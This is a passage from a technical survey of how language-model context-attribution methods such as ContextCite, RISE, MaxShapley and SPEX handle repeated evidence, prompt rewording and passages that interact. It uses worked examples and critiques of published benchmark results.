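The first collection, MMLongBench-Doc, marks the pages that contain the evidence for each answer. Of 154 usable test questions, 19.5% had a strict copy of a required fact elsewhere in the document. About half of these questions had a copy in another medium, typically a sentence that restated a chart. The rate varied a lot by document type. In a larger sample that included the questions used to develop the method, 14 of 26 questions about financial reports had a copy, compared with 1 of 24 about tutorials.

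The second collection, MMDocRAG, supplies 15 candidate quotes for each question. In 28% of 196 questions, a quote outside the official evidence was enough to establish a required fact. MMDocRAG is closer to a chatbot with a search engine, since retrieval selects passages relevant to the same question.

The true rates may be higher. Two people independently checked 60 of the questions, and in each collection both people found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had marked as having none. Correcting for this gives 30–33% for the first collection and 34–36% for the second, but 15 questions are too few for a precise correction. The development sample's rate was 43%, much higher than the test sample's, and it isn't clear why.

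Copies also affect tests that compare attributions with marked evidence, like those of TokenShapley and ARC-JSD. If a method ranks an unmarked copy first, the test counts this as an error. *One Fact, Many Places* rescored the citations of 91 systems on MMDocRAG and gave credit for copies. This reversed 11.4% of the pairwise orderings among the 65 better systems. One fine-tuned model, which cited few quotes per question, rose from 20th to 4th because the original scoring had penalized it for citing one copy of a fact instead of all of them.

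### Removing one copy or all of them

Removing a passage tests whether that passage is necessary. To test whether the answer depends on the fact, we have to remove every copy. In our example, neither A nor B is necessary, but the answer does depend on the fact. The leave-one-out scores of zero are therefore correct measures of whether each passage is necessary, but it is a mistake to read them as evidence that the model didn't use the documents.

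*One Fact, Many Places* ran a masking experiment to find out how often the two answers differ. It used 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 control facts that seemed to occur only once. Each input had six pages: the page with the marked evidence, the page with the copy if there was one, and distractors. Three models read page images with gray boxes over the masked lines, and a fourth read the text with a marker in place of each masked line. The table shows how many of the answers that were correct without masks stayed correct with them.

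| Model | Correct answers with a copy | Still correct, marked evidence masked | Still correct, all copies masked | Dependence missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% |

The last column is the share of answers that survived the first mask but not the second. In these cases, 41–56% of the total, removing only one location would make the evidence look unnecessary, even though the answer depends on the fact. Masking random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of answers, so damage to the page doesn't explain the result. On the control facts, 11–33% of correct answers survived when the marked evidence was masked.

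The samples contain only 25 to 32 answers per model, so the uncertainty is large. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the interval runs from 23% to 59%. The inputs were also chosen to contain a copy, so the percentages don't apply to prompts in general. Two of the models failed a validity check set in advance, which allowed at most 20% of the controls that needed the document to survive masking. The figures were 20.4% for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. In most of those cases, the fact was still readable somewhere, for example in a picture. This makes the effect look smaller, because the answer then survives both masks.

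If the model gives the same answer when either copy A or copy B is masked alone, it may have used A, B or both. Masking both copies together doesn't show which.

Confusing necessity with dependence matters when software acts on the result. EVICT masks the region that a model cites as its evidence, asks the question again, and withholds the answer if it stays the same. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the marked evidence, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers to questions with a copy of that evidence and 16% of its correct answers to the control questions.

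ContextCite behaved roughly as our linear surrogate predicts. With Qwen3-4B and 128 random removals, the marked evidence received about a third of the score it had in the controls, where the fact was not repeated. All locations of the fact together received about as much as the single location did in the controls. The mean rank of the marked evidence fell from 2.7 in the controls to 13.0 with copies. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different questions, 24 with copies and 44 without, and the interval for the mean rank with copies is very wide, from 3 to 29.

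Benchmarks that use masking to build their answer key may hide this weakness. DocAttriBench, for example, masks each element of a page, keeps the one whose removal hurts the answer most, and discards ambiguous cases. It retained 68% of the eligible questions without copies but only 37% with copies. *One Fact, Many Places* presents this as an association because the filtering records were not available. Still, the association fits the way the filter works, and a method could therefore do well on such a benchmark while failing on repeated content.

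### Treating the copies as one unit

The most direct remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. *One Fact, Many Places* tests an automatic version of this. A vision-language model reads the evidence, writes the fact and lists its key strings, such as "92%". A search then finds text blocks that contain a key string or resemble the fact, and the same model checks whether each block is enough on its own to establish the fact. Software masks every block that passes, along with the original evidence.

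| Blocks masked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked evidence only | 86% | 77% | 76% |
| Evidence and verified copies | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Evidence and every block with a key string | 21% | 19% | 8% |
| All annotated locations | 24% | 23% | 20% |

These are again the shares of answers that stayed correct. The verified version closes 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking all of them, while masking an equal area of unrelated text had almost no effect. The string rule closes more of the gap, but it covers three times as much text. Only 27% of the blocks it adds are real copies, compared with 61% for the verified version, because a number like "41%" can occur in a document for many unrelated reasons. The string rule also changes the result for 9.5% of the control questions, compared with 3.3% for the verified version.

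Finding the copies is still the weak point. On the test documents, after a reviewer had corrected the annotation, the detector found 55% of the pages with copies, short of the 70% recall target set beforehand. Of the pages it flagged, 68% had a copy. Any copy it misses can still let the model give the same answer, and then the test again makes the fact look unimportant.

Scoring A and B as a group corrects only some of the methods. Leave-one-out gives the group the correct 0.8, and conditional information gives it 2 bits. The gradient is still 0, because reducing both passages together by a tiny amount doesn't change our function's output to first order. Summing attention over the group still gives two thirds instead of one half. To correct the gradient and attention scores, we would have to delete the duplicate from the prompt.

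Whether two passages count as copies also depends on the question. Passages 1 and 2 both give the year, but only passage 1 says that the bridge opened on the 19th. A user who asks for the exact date needs passage 1, and grouping the two would hide that.

*Cluster Shapley*, the method of Ye and Yoganarasimhan, forms the groups from embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of whole documents. It puts documents into the same cluster only if every pair is within a chosen distance, computes Shapley values for the clusters, and splits each cluster's value equally among its members. Ye and Yoganarasimhan bound the error for document $i$ in cluster $G$ by

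$$|\tilde\phi_i-\phi_i|\le b_i+\frac{\delta}{|G|},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the document's exact Shapley value and $\tilde\phi_i$ is the approximation. The term $b_i$ is the error from clustering and splitting equally, and $\delta$ is the largest error in the estimated cluster values.

In the prime minister example, the cluster of A and B gets 0.4, or 0.2 for each passage, and D gets 0.4. The exact Shapley values of A and B were 0.13, so the 0.07 difference counts as error in the bound. The cluster-based scores may be better, though, because the combined credit for the year stays at 0.4 no matter how many passages repeat it.

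Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on 48 queries about Amazon products. GPT-4o summarized eight reviews for each query and then rated how much relevant information the summary contained. They report that Cluster Shapley needed significantly fewer evaluations than random sampling or Kernel SHAP to reach the same accuracy. Splitting the value equally among all reviews gave values that differed from the exact Shapley values by more than 150% on average. These results show that the clusters are a useful shortcut, but the study didn't test whether they contain true copies. A false version of passage 1 that gives the year as 1958 would probably have almost the same embedding as the original, and would receive an equal share of the credit for "1932".

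### Sharing credit by key point

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid the need to group whole documents. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates from 0 to 1 how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources $I$ is

$$U(I)=\sum_j w_j\max_{i\in I}v_{ij},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the rating of source $i$ for point $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of the point. Because of the maximum, a second source for the same point adds nothing unless its support is stronger.

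The Shapley values of this formula are easy to compute, since the sources that reach a given level of support share the credit for it equally. Suppose passage 1 gets a rating of 1.0 for the opening year and passage 2 gets 0.7, perhaps because its wording is vaguer. They share the first 0.7 equally, and passage 1 alone gets the remaining 0.3, so their final scores are 0.65 and 0.35. Two exact copies, both rated 1.0, would get 0.5 each.

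Patel and colleagues compared the highest-scored sources with human judgements of relevance on 295 questions from three datasets, with six sources per question. On MuSiQue, the average overlap was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the method used 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required. None of the tests deliberately added copies, so the evidence for how the method handles repetition is mathematical.

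The larger limitation is that MaxShapley never reruns the model that wrote the answer, so its scores measure how well each source supports the answer rather than how much it contributed to it. That may be acceptable for deciding how much to pay publishers, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know what the model relied on.

Payment also raises the question of whether a second source for the same point should increase the total payment. Patel and colleagues describe a variant in which each further source adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the first one's value. With $\lambda=0.5$, two fully supporting passages would share a total of 1.5, or 0.75 each. They advise caution because the formula treats two independent reports, which strengthen a claim, the same as two printings of one agency story, which don't.

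Even without this bonus, equal sharing rewards duplication. If two publishers each have one passage that fully supports a point, each gets half of the credit. If the first publisher posts its passage on a second site and the search engine retrieves both versions, the credit is split equally among three passages, and the first publisher's share rises to two thirds. Cluster Shapley has the same problem if all three passages fall into one cluster. Dividing the credit among owners before dividing it among documents would prevent this, if the platform knows who owns each document.

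## Do the scores hold when the prompt changes and the answer does not?

In the earlier example, swapping passages 1 and 2 left the answer at "1932" but lowered the score of passage 1 from 0.30 to 0.14. It is tempting to blame the attribution method, but there are three possible causes:

- Sampling noise: the method uses random masks, and a new set of masks would have changed the score even without the swap.
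- Sensitivity to wording or order: the score responds to a feature of the prompt that makes no difference to how the model gets its answer.
- A change in reliance: the model now takes the year from passage 2, so the score of passage 1 should fall.

### Telling the causes apart

We can measure the noise by running the method again on the same prompt with new masks. The two ContextCite runs described earlier had a rank correlation of only 0.46, so we can't expect a higher value after a harmless rewording. If the noise is independent between runs, and two runs on the same prompt have a correlation of $r$, then roughly

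$$\rho_{\text{observed}}\approx r\times\rho_{\text{true}}.$$

With a score reliability of $r=0.46$, an observed correlation of 0.40 between two wordings corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.87, so most of the apparent instability would be noise.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, but for connections inside a model rather than parts of a prompt. It traced the connections that matter when a model rates text, reworded the instructions, and traced them again. On one task with Qwen2.5-7B, the two sets of 200 connections overlapped by 74.9%. For comparison, tracing two halves of the data separately gave an overlap of 65–70%, and choosing connections at random gave less than 5%. Rewording the instructions therefore made about as much difference as using different data.

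Attention weights, gradients and leave-one-out scores for a fixed answer don't use random masks, so computing them again on the same prompt gives the same scores, apart from tiny numerical differences. Noise therefore cannot explain a larger difference in scores when the prompt changes.

Separating a method's sensitivity to wording from a change in what the model relies on is harder, because it requires evidence from outside the method. For attention scores, we could delete each passage before and after swapping their order. If the deletions have the same effects in both orders but the attention scores differ, the scores are probably only sensitive to order. This check doesn't work well when the passages are copies, because deleting either alone may have no effect even if the model has switched from one to the other.

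With leave-one-out, a changed score always means that the model's response to that deletion has changed, though this response may not be what we wanted to measure.

### The RISE experiments

Sengupta and colleagues tested stability on prompts from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They mainly used GPT-2, and the appendix also lists OPT and Mistral. They split each prompt into system instructions, task instructions, the question and retrieved chunks of text. Then they duplicated instructions, added overlapping chunks, reworded text or changed the order. They scored the explanations only when the model's output stayed the same.

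GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was not trained to follow instructions, so repeating an instruction may affect it differently from a modern chatbot. The main test, apparently on 20 examples, gave these results:

| Method | Rank stability (higher is better) | Top-5 overlap (higher is better) | Dup-Split (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| RISE | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
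| Perturbation | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.73 ± 0.06 |

RISE has the least stable rankings by a wide margin and the lowest top-5 overlap, which may be close to chance. Sengupta and colleagues don't say how many units the prompts contained, but their example prompt has five units before any duplication. With seven units, two random rankings would share an average of 5/7 (0.71) of their top five.

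Attention scores better than RISE on Dup-Split, the measure that RISE should do best on, and RISE beats only perturbation. RISE's score of exactly 0.50, with no variation, is also odd. Sengupta and colleagues give no formula for Dup-Split, but one natural choice is 1 minus the largest copy's share of the credit. Two copies with equal scores would then always give 0.50, the worst possible value for two copies. We would expect this result from RISE, since it treats exact copies alike. But perturbation's 0.73 would require at least four copies under this formula, so the actual definition may be different.

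The appendix breaks down the results for RISE by type of change:

| Change to the prompt | Rank stability | Top-5 overlap | Dup-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 0.74 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.06 | 0.07 ± 0.04 |
| Paraphrase | 0.69 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.08 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
| Reordering | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.88 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |

Sengupta and colleagues call these figures a breakdown of the main results, but the three stability values average 0.72, compared with 0.31 in the main results, and the Dup-Split values average 0.08, compared with 0.50. The two tables must come from different examples, models or versions of RISE. The appendix table has no baselines, so we can't tell whether attention and perturbation would also have done better under its conditions. Even its best stability value is below the 0.81 that perturbation reached in the main test.

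A second test ran GPT-2 on 30 prompts with overlapping chunks. Its faithfulness gap compares the drop in the answer's log-probability when we remove the two highest-scored units with the drop when we remove the two lowest-scored ones. The split index measures how much a method divides credit between overlapping chunks.

| Method | Faithfulness gap (higher is better) | Split index (lower is better) |
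|---|---|---|
| Attention | −3.15 ± 6.77 | 0.8445 ± 0.0914 |
| Leave-one-out | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.0139 ± 0.0749 |
| RISE | 3.79 ± 5.48 | 0.0139 ± 0.0749 |

Attention does badly here because removing the units it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. Sengupta and colleagues present this as a baseline failure that RISE fixes, but leave-one-out perturbation has the same figures as RISE, so this test provides no evidence for RISE over the simpler method. The figures may be identical because the code used deletion to compute RISE. The match also makes the main test harder to interpret, because RISE and perturbation had very different results there.

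The split index may not mean much either. Its mean of 0.0139 and standard deviation of 0.0749 are what we would get if 29 of the 30 prompts scored 0 and one scored 0.417. Other combinations are possible, but most of the values are probably at or near 0. An index of 0 could mean that one chunk received all the credit, or that neither received any and the code recorded 0. The second is plausible because leave-one-out often gives no credit to either of two overlapping chunks.

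### Does deliberate reallocation explain the low stability?

Sengupta and colleagues reply that the low rank stability is intentional. RISE moves credit away from redundant copies and towards units with unique information, so the rankings should change when a prompt contains more repetition.

This could explain a large drop. Suppose a prompt has five units with different scores, and we add an exact copy of the highest-ranked one. Ideal RISE gives that unit a score of 0, so it falls from first to last and the other four each move up one place. The squared rank differences sum to $16+4=20$, so $\rho=1-120/120=0$. If we instead duplicate the unit in second, third, fourth or fifth place, $\rho$ is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 or 1, respectively. The average over all five cases is 0.6.

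But rewording or reordering a prompt adds no copy, so reallocation should not change the ranking. If the reply were correct, the scores would be least stable under duplication. In the appendix they are most stable under duplication, at 0.74, compared with 0.69 for paraphrase and 0.72 for reordering. These differences are small compared with the variation between examples, but they don't support the reply.

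The reply also conflicts with other claims in the paper. Under Proposition 1, redundant text leaves the original scores unchanged, which would imply a rank stability of 1. If good explanations should instead change under duplication, low stability cannot count against attention and perturbation either. Sengupta and colleagues define every score change under an unchanged output as instability in the explanation, yet they attribute the variation of RISE under paraphrase to real changes in how the output depends on the context.

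Leaving the duplicated unit out of the ranking would be a simple test of the reply. An exact copy doesn't change the conditional information of any other unit, because the original already contains everything in the copy, so the order of the other units should stay the same. If the correlation between their rankings before and after duplication is close to 1, the low stability comes from reallocation. If it is still low, there must be another cause. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

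### Is the question necessary or informative?

Ideal leave-one-out also gives 0 to exact copies, so reallocation should lower its stability as well. Part of the reason that perturbation still reached 0.81 may be visible in one of the examples from Sengupta and colleagues:

| Unit | RISE-Lite | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Context 1 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Context 2 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
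| Context 3 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Question | about 0 | 0.92 |

Perturbation already gives the system instruction a score of 0, so duplicating the instruction can hardly lower its rank. The question is likely to rank first in every version of the prompt. In a five-unit prompt, one unit ranking first every time gives an average $\rho$ of 0.5, even if the other four units are in random order each time.

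Sengupta and colleagues consider the question's high perturbation score a failure. They argue that removing the question disrupts the output whatever the evidence contains, so perturbation does not distinguish structural necessity from information. They explain the question's near-zero RISE-Lite score by saying that the other units make the question recoverable. This seems unlikely for SQuAD, which usually has several questions about the same passage.

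The question is clearly necessary, since the model can't know what to answer without it. Whether it is also informative depends on what varies between the sampled prompts. Suppose the bridge prompt has only one passage, which gives the opening year and the length of the arch, and the model always answers correctly from it. We can vary the question (opening year or length), the year in the passage (1932 or 1958), or both, with all versions equally likely:

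| What varies | Information from the question | Information from the passage | RISE score of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the year | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Only the question | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Both, independently | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.67 |

In the last row, the passage provides 1 bit when the question asks for the year and 0 bits when it asks for the length, so its average is 0.5 bits. The model behaves the same way in all three rows, and only the choice of prompts changes the question's score from 0 to 1.

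The 0.92 from perturbation is a reasonable measure of how much the answer depends on having a question, but it doesn't help someone compare the passages. ContextCite avoids this problem by keeping the question in place and scoring only the sources. If we ignore the question's score in the example above, both methods rank context 2 first. They still disagree about how much the other units matter, but by much less than when the question is included.

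### The same answer can hide a change in reliance

Sengupta and colleagues treat the output as preserved if the decoded answer or the most likely next token stays the same. This condition is too weak to guarantee that the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

Suppose we reword the passages and the probability of "1932" falls from 0.95 to 0.60. It is still the most likely answer, so the test counts the output as preserved. If the model would give "1932" a probability of 0.50 without any passages, the original passages raised the probability by 0.45 and the reworded ones raise it by only 0.10. A good method's scores should reflect this difference. The next-token distribution, which is the main target of RISE, has also changed considerably. If all the remaining probability belongs to one other answer, the KL divergence between the old distribution and the new one is 0.48 bits.

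Output probabilities seem to shift often when a prompt is reworded. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared several models' output distributions across paraphrases of the same sentence. The KL divergence was below 0.15 for some pretrained models, above 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and above 1.0 for the Dolly models. The comparison appears to include paraphrases that changed the answer, so we can't tell from it how large the shifts are when the answer stays the same.

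A model's reliance on a passage can change even if its output distribution doesn't. In the earlier example, "1932" has a probability of 0.9 with either passage or both, and 0.1 with neither. Suppose we make passage 2 vaguer, so that it gives only 0.7 alone, but both passages together still give 0.9. Deleting passage 1 used to have no effect, but now it lowers the probability by 0.2. The Shapley values change from 0.4 each to 0.5 for passage 1 and 0.3 for passage 2. These changes are correct, but a test that requires constant scores would penalize them.

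There is also evidence that a model can reach the same answer through different computations. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B a counting task in five phrasings. Two of them produced the correct answer, 10. But when the researchers converted the model's internal state before layer 26 into its most likely digit or number, they got 10 for one phrasing and 8 for the other. For the original phrasing, they also got 10, but the model answered 14. Although this is only one model on one task, it shows that identical answers are weak evidence that the model computed them the same way. A different internal state doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on different parts of the prompt.

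*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) studied rewrites of multiple-choice questions that kept the task the same. It found that two rewrites could both move the model's internal state far while only one changed the answer. Three quantities helped predict whether a correct answer would become wrong: how far ahead the correct answer was before the rewrite, how far the rewrite moved the internal state, and how much the model amplified that movement. Keeping only the cases with unchanged answers may therefore select prompts where the model was confident, as well as those where the rewrite had little effect on its internal state.

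A stricter stability test would limit how far the whole output distribution may move and check that deleting units, alone and in groups, has similar effects before and after the prompt change. This requires many more model passes, and any limit is somewhat arbitrary, but it would remove many of the cases where the scores ought to change.

### Other measurements of stability

Sengupta and colleagues tested no gradient method, and few other studies compare attention, gradients and perturbation on generative models under harmless rewording. Pramanik and colleagues include all three, using attention rollout, integrated gradients and ContextCite as baselines for HETA. They switched sentences between active and passive voice and measured the rank correlation of the scores. In a separate test, they added noise to the embeddings and measured how much the scores varied. They report that HETA was the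 most stable method in these tests.

Rewording makes token scores hard to compare, however. If "The premier opened the bridge" becomes "The bridge was opened by the premier", "was" and "by" have no counterpart in the original, so the correlation depends on how the researchers match the tokens. Unlike integrated gradients and attention rollout, ContextCite also uses random masks, which can change its scores even when the prompt stays the same. A fair comparison therefore needs repeated runs on the unchanged prompt.

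*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of variation in separate tests. gSMILE removes or replaces words in a prompt, has the model answer each altered version, and measures how much the answer's meaning changes. It then fits a weighted linear surrogate that gives each word a score. The stability test added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. The noise test repeated the analysis ten times on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", with 64 perturbations per run.

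| Model | Jaccard index after adding a token | Standard deviation over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.0046 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 | 0.0663 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.0331 |

If each set contained five words, keeping three of them would give a Jaccard index of 3/7, or 0.43. That is a large change for one added token. But the model with the highest index also had by far the least noise, so noise may explain at least some of the difference between models. We can't calculate how much, because the two tests used different measures and mostly different prompts. The stability test also wasn't limited to cases where the answer stayed the same.

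Because gSMILE generates new answers, the noise can come from the model as well as from the masks. We could isolate the model's variation by repeating a run with the same masks. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) studies how this randomness affects Shapley values, whose usual guarantees assume that the same input always gives the same output. For example, two units with the same effect should get the same score, but if the model samples a new answer for every subset, two identical passages can get different scores by chance. Rescoring a fixed answer, as ContextCite does, avoids this source of noise.

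*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) tested attention scores on ten sentences, keeping the text the same and changing the model. It scored each token by the average attention it received over all heads and layers. Across ten copies of a model with slightly altered weights, the mean rank correlation was 0.637. When the researchers fine-tuned the model five times with different random seeds, the order of 14.5% of adjacent token pairs was unstable. They call this evidence preliminary. It is relevant to comparing attention scores before and after a model update, but it doesn't show how the scores respond to a new prompt.

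*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests SHAP on sentiment classifiers, not generative models. Replacing words with synonyms at a rate of 20% lowered the paper's stability score by about 9–14% for BERT and RoBERTa. The score compares explanations of different texts with the same sentiment, not explanations of a text and its own paraphrase, so a drop from 0.110 to 0.095, as for BERT on one test set, doesn't show how many individual explanations changed. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that the score also includes noise from SHAP itself.

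The effect of paraphrasing may also depend on the size of the units. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) trains a model to find the parts of a conversation that led a chatbot to give an unsafe response. The model, which doesn't belong to any of the four families, learned from replays in which the researchers replaced a turn or a shorter span with neutral text and measured whether the conversation became safer. When they paraphrased the user's turns, its F1 score for finding the right turns fell from 61.9 to 46.9, while its score for finding the right spans only fell from 91.4 to 88.0. The paper concludes that choosing between turns is more sensitive to wording than finding the relevant words within a turn. Some of the drop could also reflect a real change in how the paraphrased turns affect the chatbot.

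## How much of the context's structure does each method see?

Sengupta and colleagues rate perturbation and RISE as context-level, and attention and gradients as not, but they never define the term. It presumably means that a method scores whole passages or instructions instead of tokens. Such a method can still miss interactions between passages, or fail to separate their effect from that of knowledge stored in the weights.

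### Tokens, sentences and passages

Token scores are the most precise. They can pick out "1932" in passage 1, while with a passage score the reader has to find it. But a single token often means little by itself, and passages are the pieces that a search engine adds to a prompt and a developer can remove.

For attention and gradient methods, summing token scores favours long passages, as we saw earlier. This problem gets worse as the prompt gets longer, because every irrelevant token gets a little of the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, measured this by hiding a sentence with an invented password in unrelated text and asking Llama-2-7B for the password. They tested seven methods, including gradient norms, input times gradient and AT2. Irrelevant text received more than half of the total score even in the shortest prompts, and over 90% in prompts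 of 10,000 tokens. Punctuation and common words like "the" and "of" received a disproportionate share.

These figures matter less if we only want to rank passages. Suppose 100 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt are relevant, and each irrelevant token gets one fiftieth of a relevant token's score. The irrelevant text then gets 66% of the total score, but a relevant 20-token sentence still outscores any irrelevant passage shorter than 1,000 tokens.

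Signed scores can also cancel when added. If input times gradient gives +0.5 to "1932", +0.3 to "opened", −0.7 to "March" and 0 to the other tokens, passage 1 gets only 0.1. Adding absolute values gives 1.5, but then a token that works against the answer counts as much as one that supports it. Absolute values also accumulate more noise. If 40 tokens each have an error of 0.05 with a random sign, the absolute errors add up to 2, while the signed errors typically add up to about 0.3.

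Perturbation avoids this choice by deleting the whole passage and measuring the joint effect. Conditional information also treats the passage as one variable, but the scores of its parts needn't add up to its own score. If a passage states the same year in two sentences, each sentence can score 0 bits while the passage scores 2. A group can't score less than any one of its members, because by the chain rule its information equals what the other members provide plus what that member adds. Sengupta and colleagues mistakenly suggest in their appendix that it could.

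The boundaries between units also matter. When Abbas and colleagues replaced dates in retrieved passages, they first changed only the body text. A model could still read the true date in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and they wrongly counted its answer as coming from memory. Changing the titles too, and discarding cases where the question contained the date, roughly halved the measured rates.

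### The size of the target

The main experiment by Abbas and colleagues used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions, with five retrieved passages each. The models were five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each method had to separate claims that came from memory from claims that came from the passages:

| What the method compares | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
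| One answer token, with and without all the passages | 0.79 |
| The answer sentence, with and without all the passages | 0.70 and 0.67 |
| The answer sentence, with individual passages removed or kept | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| The answer sentence and what the passages support | 0.51 |

Abbas and colleagues label the first three rows token, sentence and passage level, but these labels mix changes in the target with changes in how much context is removed. The first two rows differ only in the target. A sentence has about a dozen tokens, and only one carries the disputed date, so averaging over the sentence dilutes the signal. The second and third rows have the same target, but the third removes less of the context. The results favour a small target but not small context units, since removing all the passages worked better than removing one.

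The gain from the smaller target was statistically significant on only three of the six models. Using the smaller target also requires knowing which token is in dispute. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in the answer instead, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### When the answer needs two passages

In the prime minister example, the answer needs two passages. Passage A gives the year the bridge opened, and passage B now lists prime ministers by year. The probability of the right answer is 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 with one or neither. The table compares this case with the earlier one, in which the two passages were copies.

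| Score for each passage | Answer needs both | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Shapley values are the same in both cases. If the answer needs both passages, the one added second gets all the credit, and if the passages are copies, the one added first does. Averaging over the two orders removes this difference. The linear surrogate also has the same coefficients in both cases, and it explains two thirds of the variance each time. We could infer from its poor fit that it misses some structure, but not which structure it misses.

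To separate the cases, we can calculate a *pair term*:

$$\Delta_{AB}=v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$$

Here $v$ is the probability of the answer with the given passages present. The pair term is $0.9-0.1-0.1+0.1=0.8$ when the answer needs both passages, and $0.9-0.9-0.9+0.1=-0.8$ when the passages are copies. It is 0 when the effects of the passages add up.

For two passages, leave-one-out needs only one extra run, with both removed, to find the pair term. The term equals the sum of the two leave-one-out scores minus the effect of removing both passages, which is $1.6-0.8=0.8$ in the first case and $0-0.8=-0.8$ in the second.

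With more than two passages, the pair term depends on which others are present. *MultiSHAP* (2025), which studies pairs made of an image patch and a word, averages this term over all sets of the other units, as the Shapley value does for single units. It interprets negative values as conflict or redundancy, so the sign alone doesn't distinguish a repeated passage from a contradictory one. The sign can also depend on whether the term is computed from probabilities or log-probabilities.

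Gradients can detect pairs in principle. The function $0.1+0.8ab$, where $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 1, is a simple example in which the answer needs both passages. Its derivative with respect to $a$ and then $b$ is 0.8, the same as the pair term, and the corresponding function for copies gives −0.8. Ordinary gradient methods use only first derivatives, while HETA uses second derivatives but reduces them to one score per token. Attention weights between the two passages might show that the model combines them, but the usual scores average out this detail, and even a strong connection wouldn't prove that the answer needs both.

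The conditional-information counterpart is *interaction information*, which *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses to compare search systems. It follows the opposite convention, with positive values for redundancy and negative values for synergy:

$$I(A;Y)-I(A;Y\mid B)$$

This is 2 bits for the copies that state one of four equally likely years, and −1 bit for the two switches. It measures redundancy minus synergy, so the two can cancel. RISE calculates only the second term and doesn't report pairs. It gives the two switches 0.5 each. It would also give 0.5 each to two passages that supply separate halves of a two-part answer, although each of those passages is useful by itself.

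MaxShapley handles overlap but cannot represent this kind of cooperation. Patel and colleagues describe sources with complementary information as cooperating, but their formula scores each key point by its highest-rated source and adds up the scores. If two sources support a point with ratings of $a$ and $b$, the pair term is $\max(a,b)-a-b=-\min(a,b)$, which is never positive, so the formula has no natural way to represent a point that requires facts from both sources.

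Interactions also make scores depend on how we divide the text. Suppose the answer needs passage B and both sentences of passage A. If we treat each passage as a unit, A and B each get a Shapley value of 0.4. If we split A into its two sentences, each of the three units gets 0.27, so A's total rises to 0.53 and B's score falls, although the prompt is the same.

### Finding interactions in long prompts

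A context of 128 sentences has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three. Testing each group separately is impractical, and ordinary interaction methods handle only about 20 units.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important groups without listing every possible group. It expresses the model's output under masking as a sum with one coefficient for each possible group of units. In our two-passage example, the coefficient for the pair is a quarter of the pair term. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large. It chooses the masks using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover damaged messages. Each important group then leaves a recognizable pattern in the outputs, and a decoder identifies the groups from these patterns.

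Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with a small classifier, and on HotpotQA and DROP with Llama-3.2-3B. DROP asks questions that require operations such as counting or sorting facts in a paragraph. They measured how well each method predicted the model's output under new random masks. SPEX did up to about 20% better than methods that give each unit one score. Like the linear datamodeling score, this test favours methods that learn from random removals.

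The HotpotQA results are a more independent check. SPEX recovered more of the sentences that annotators had marked as necessary than the other interaction methods did. In one context of 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX ranked as most important was exactly the three marked sentences.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this by about a factor of ten by using the fact that important large groups usually contain important smaller ones. In a review classifier and an image-captioning task, when one member was dropped from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so ProxySPEX fits a series of them to the model's outputs on masked inputs. Each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the important groups are then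 extracted from the trees.

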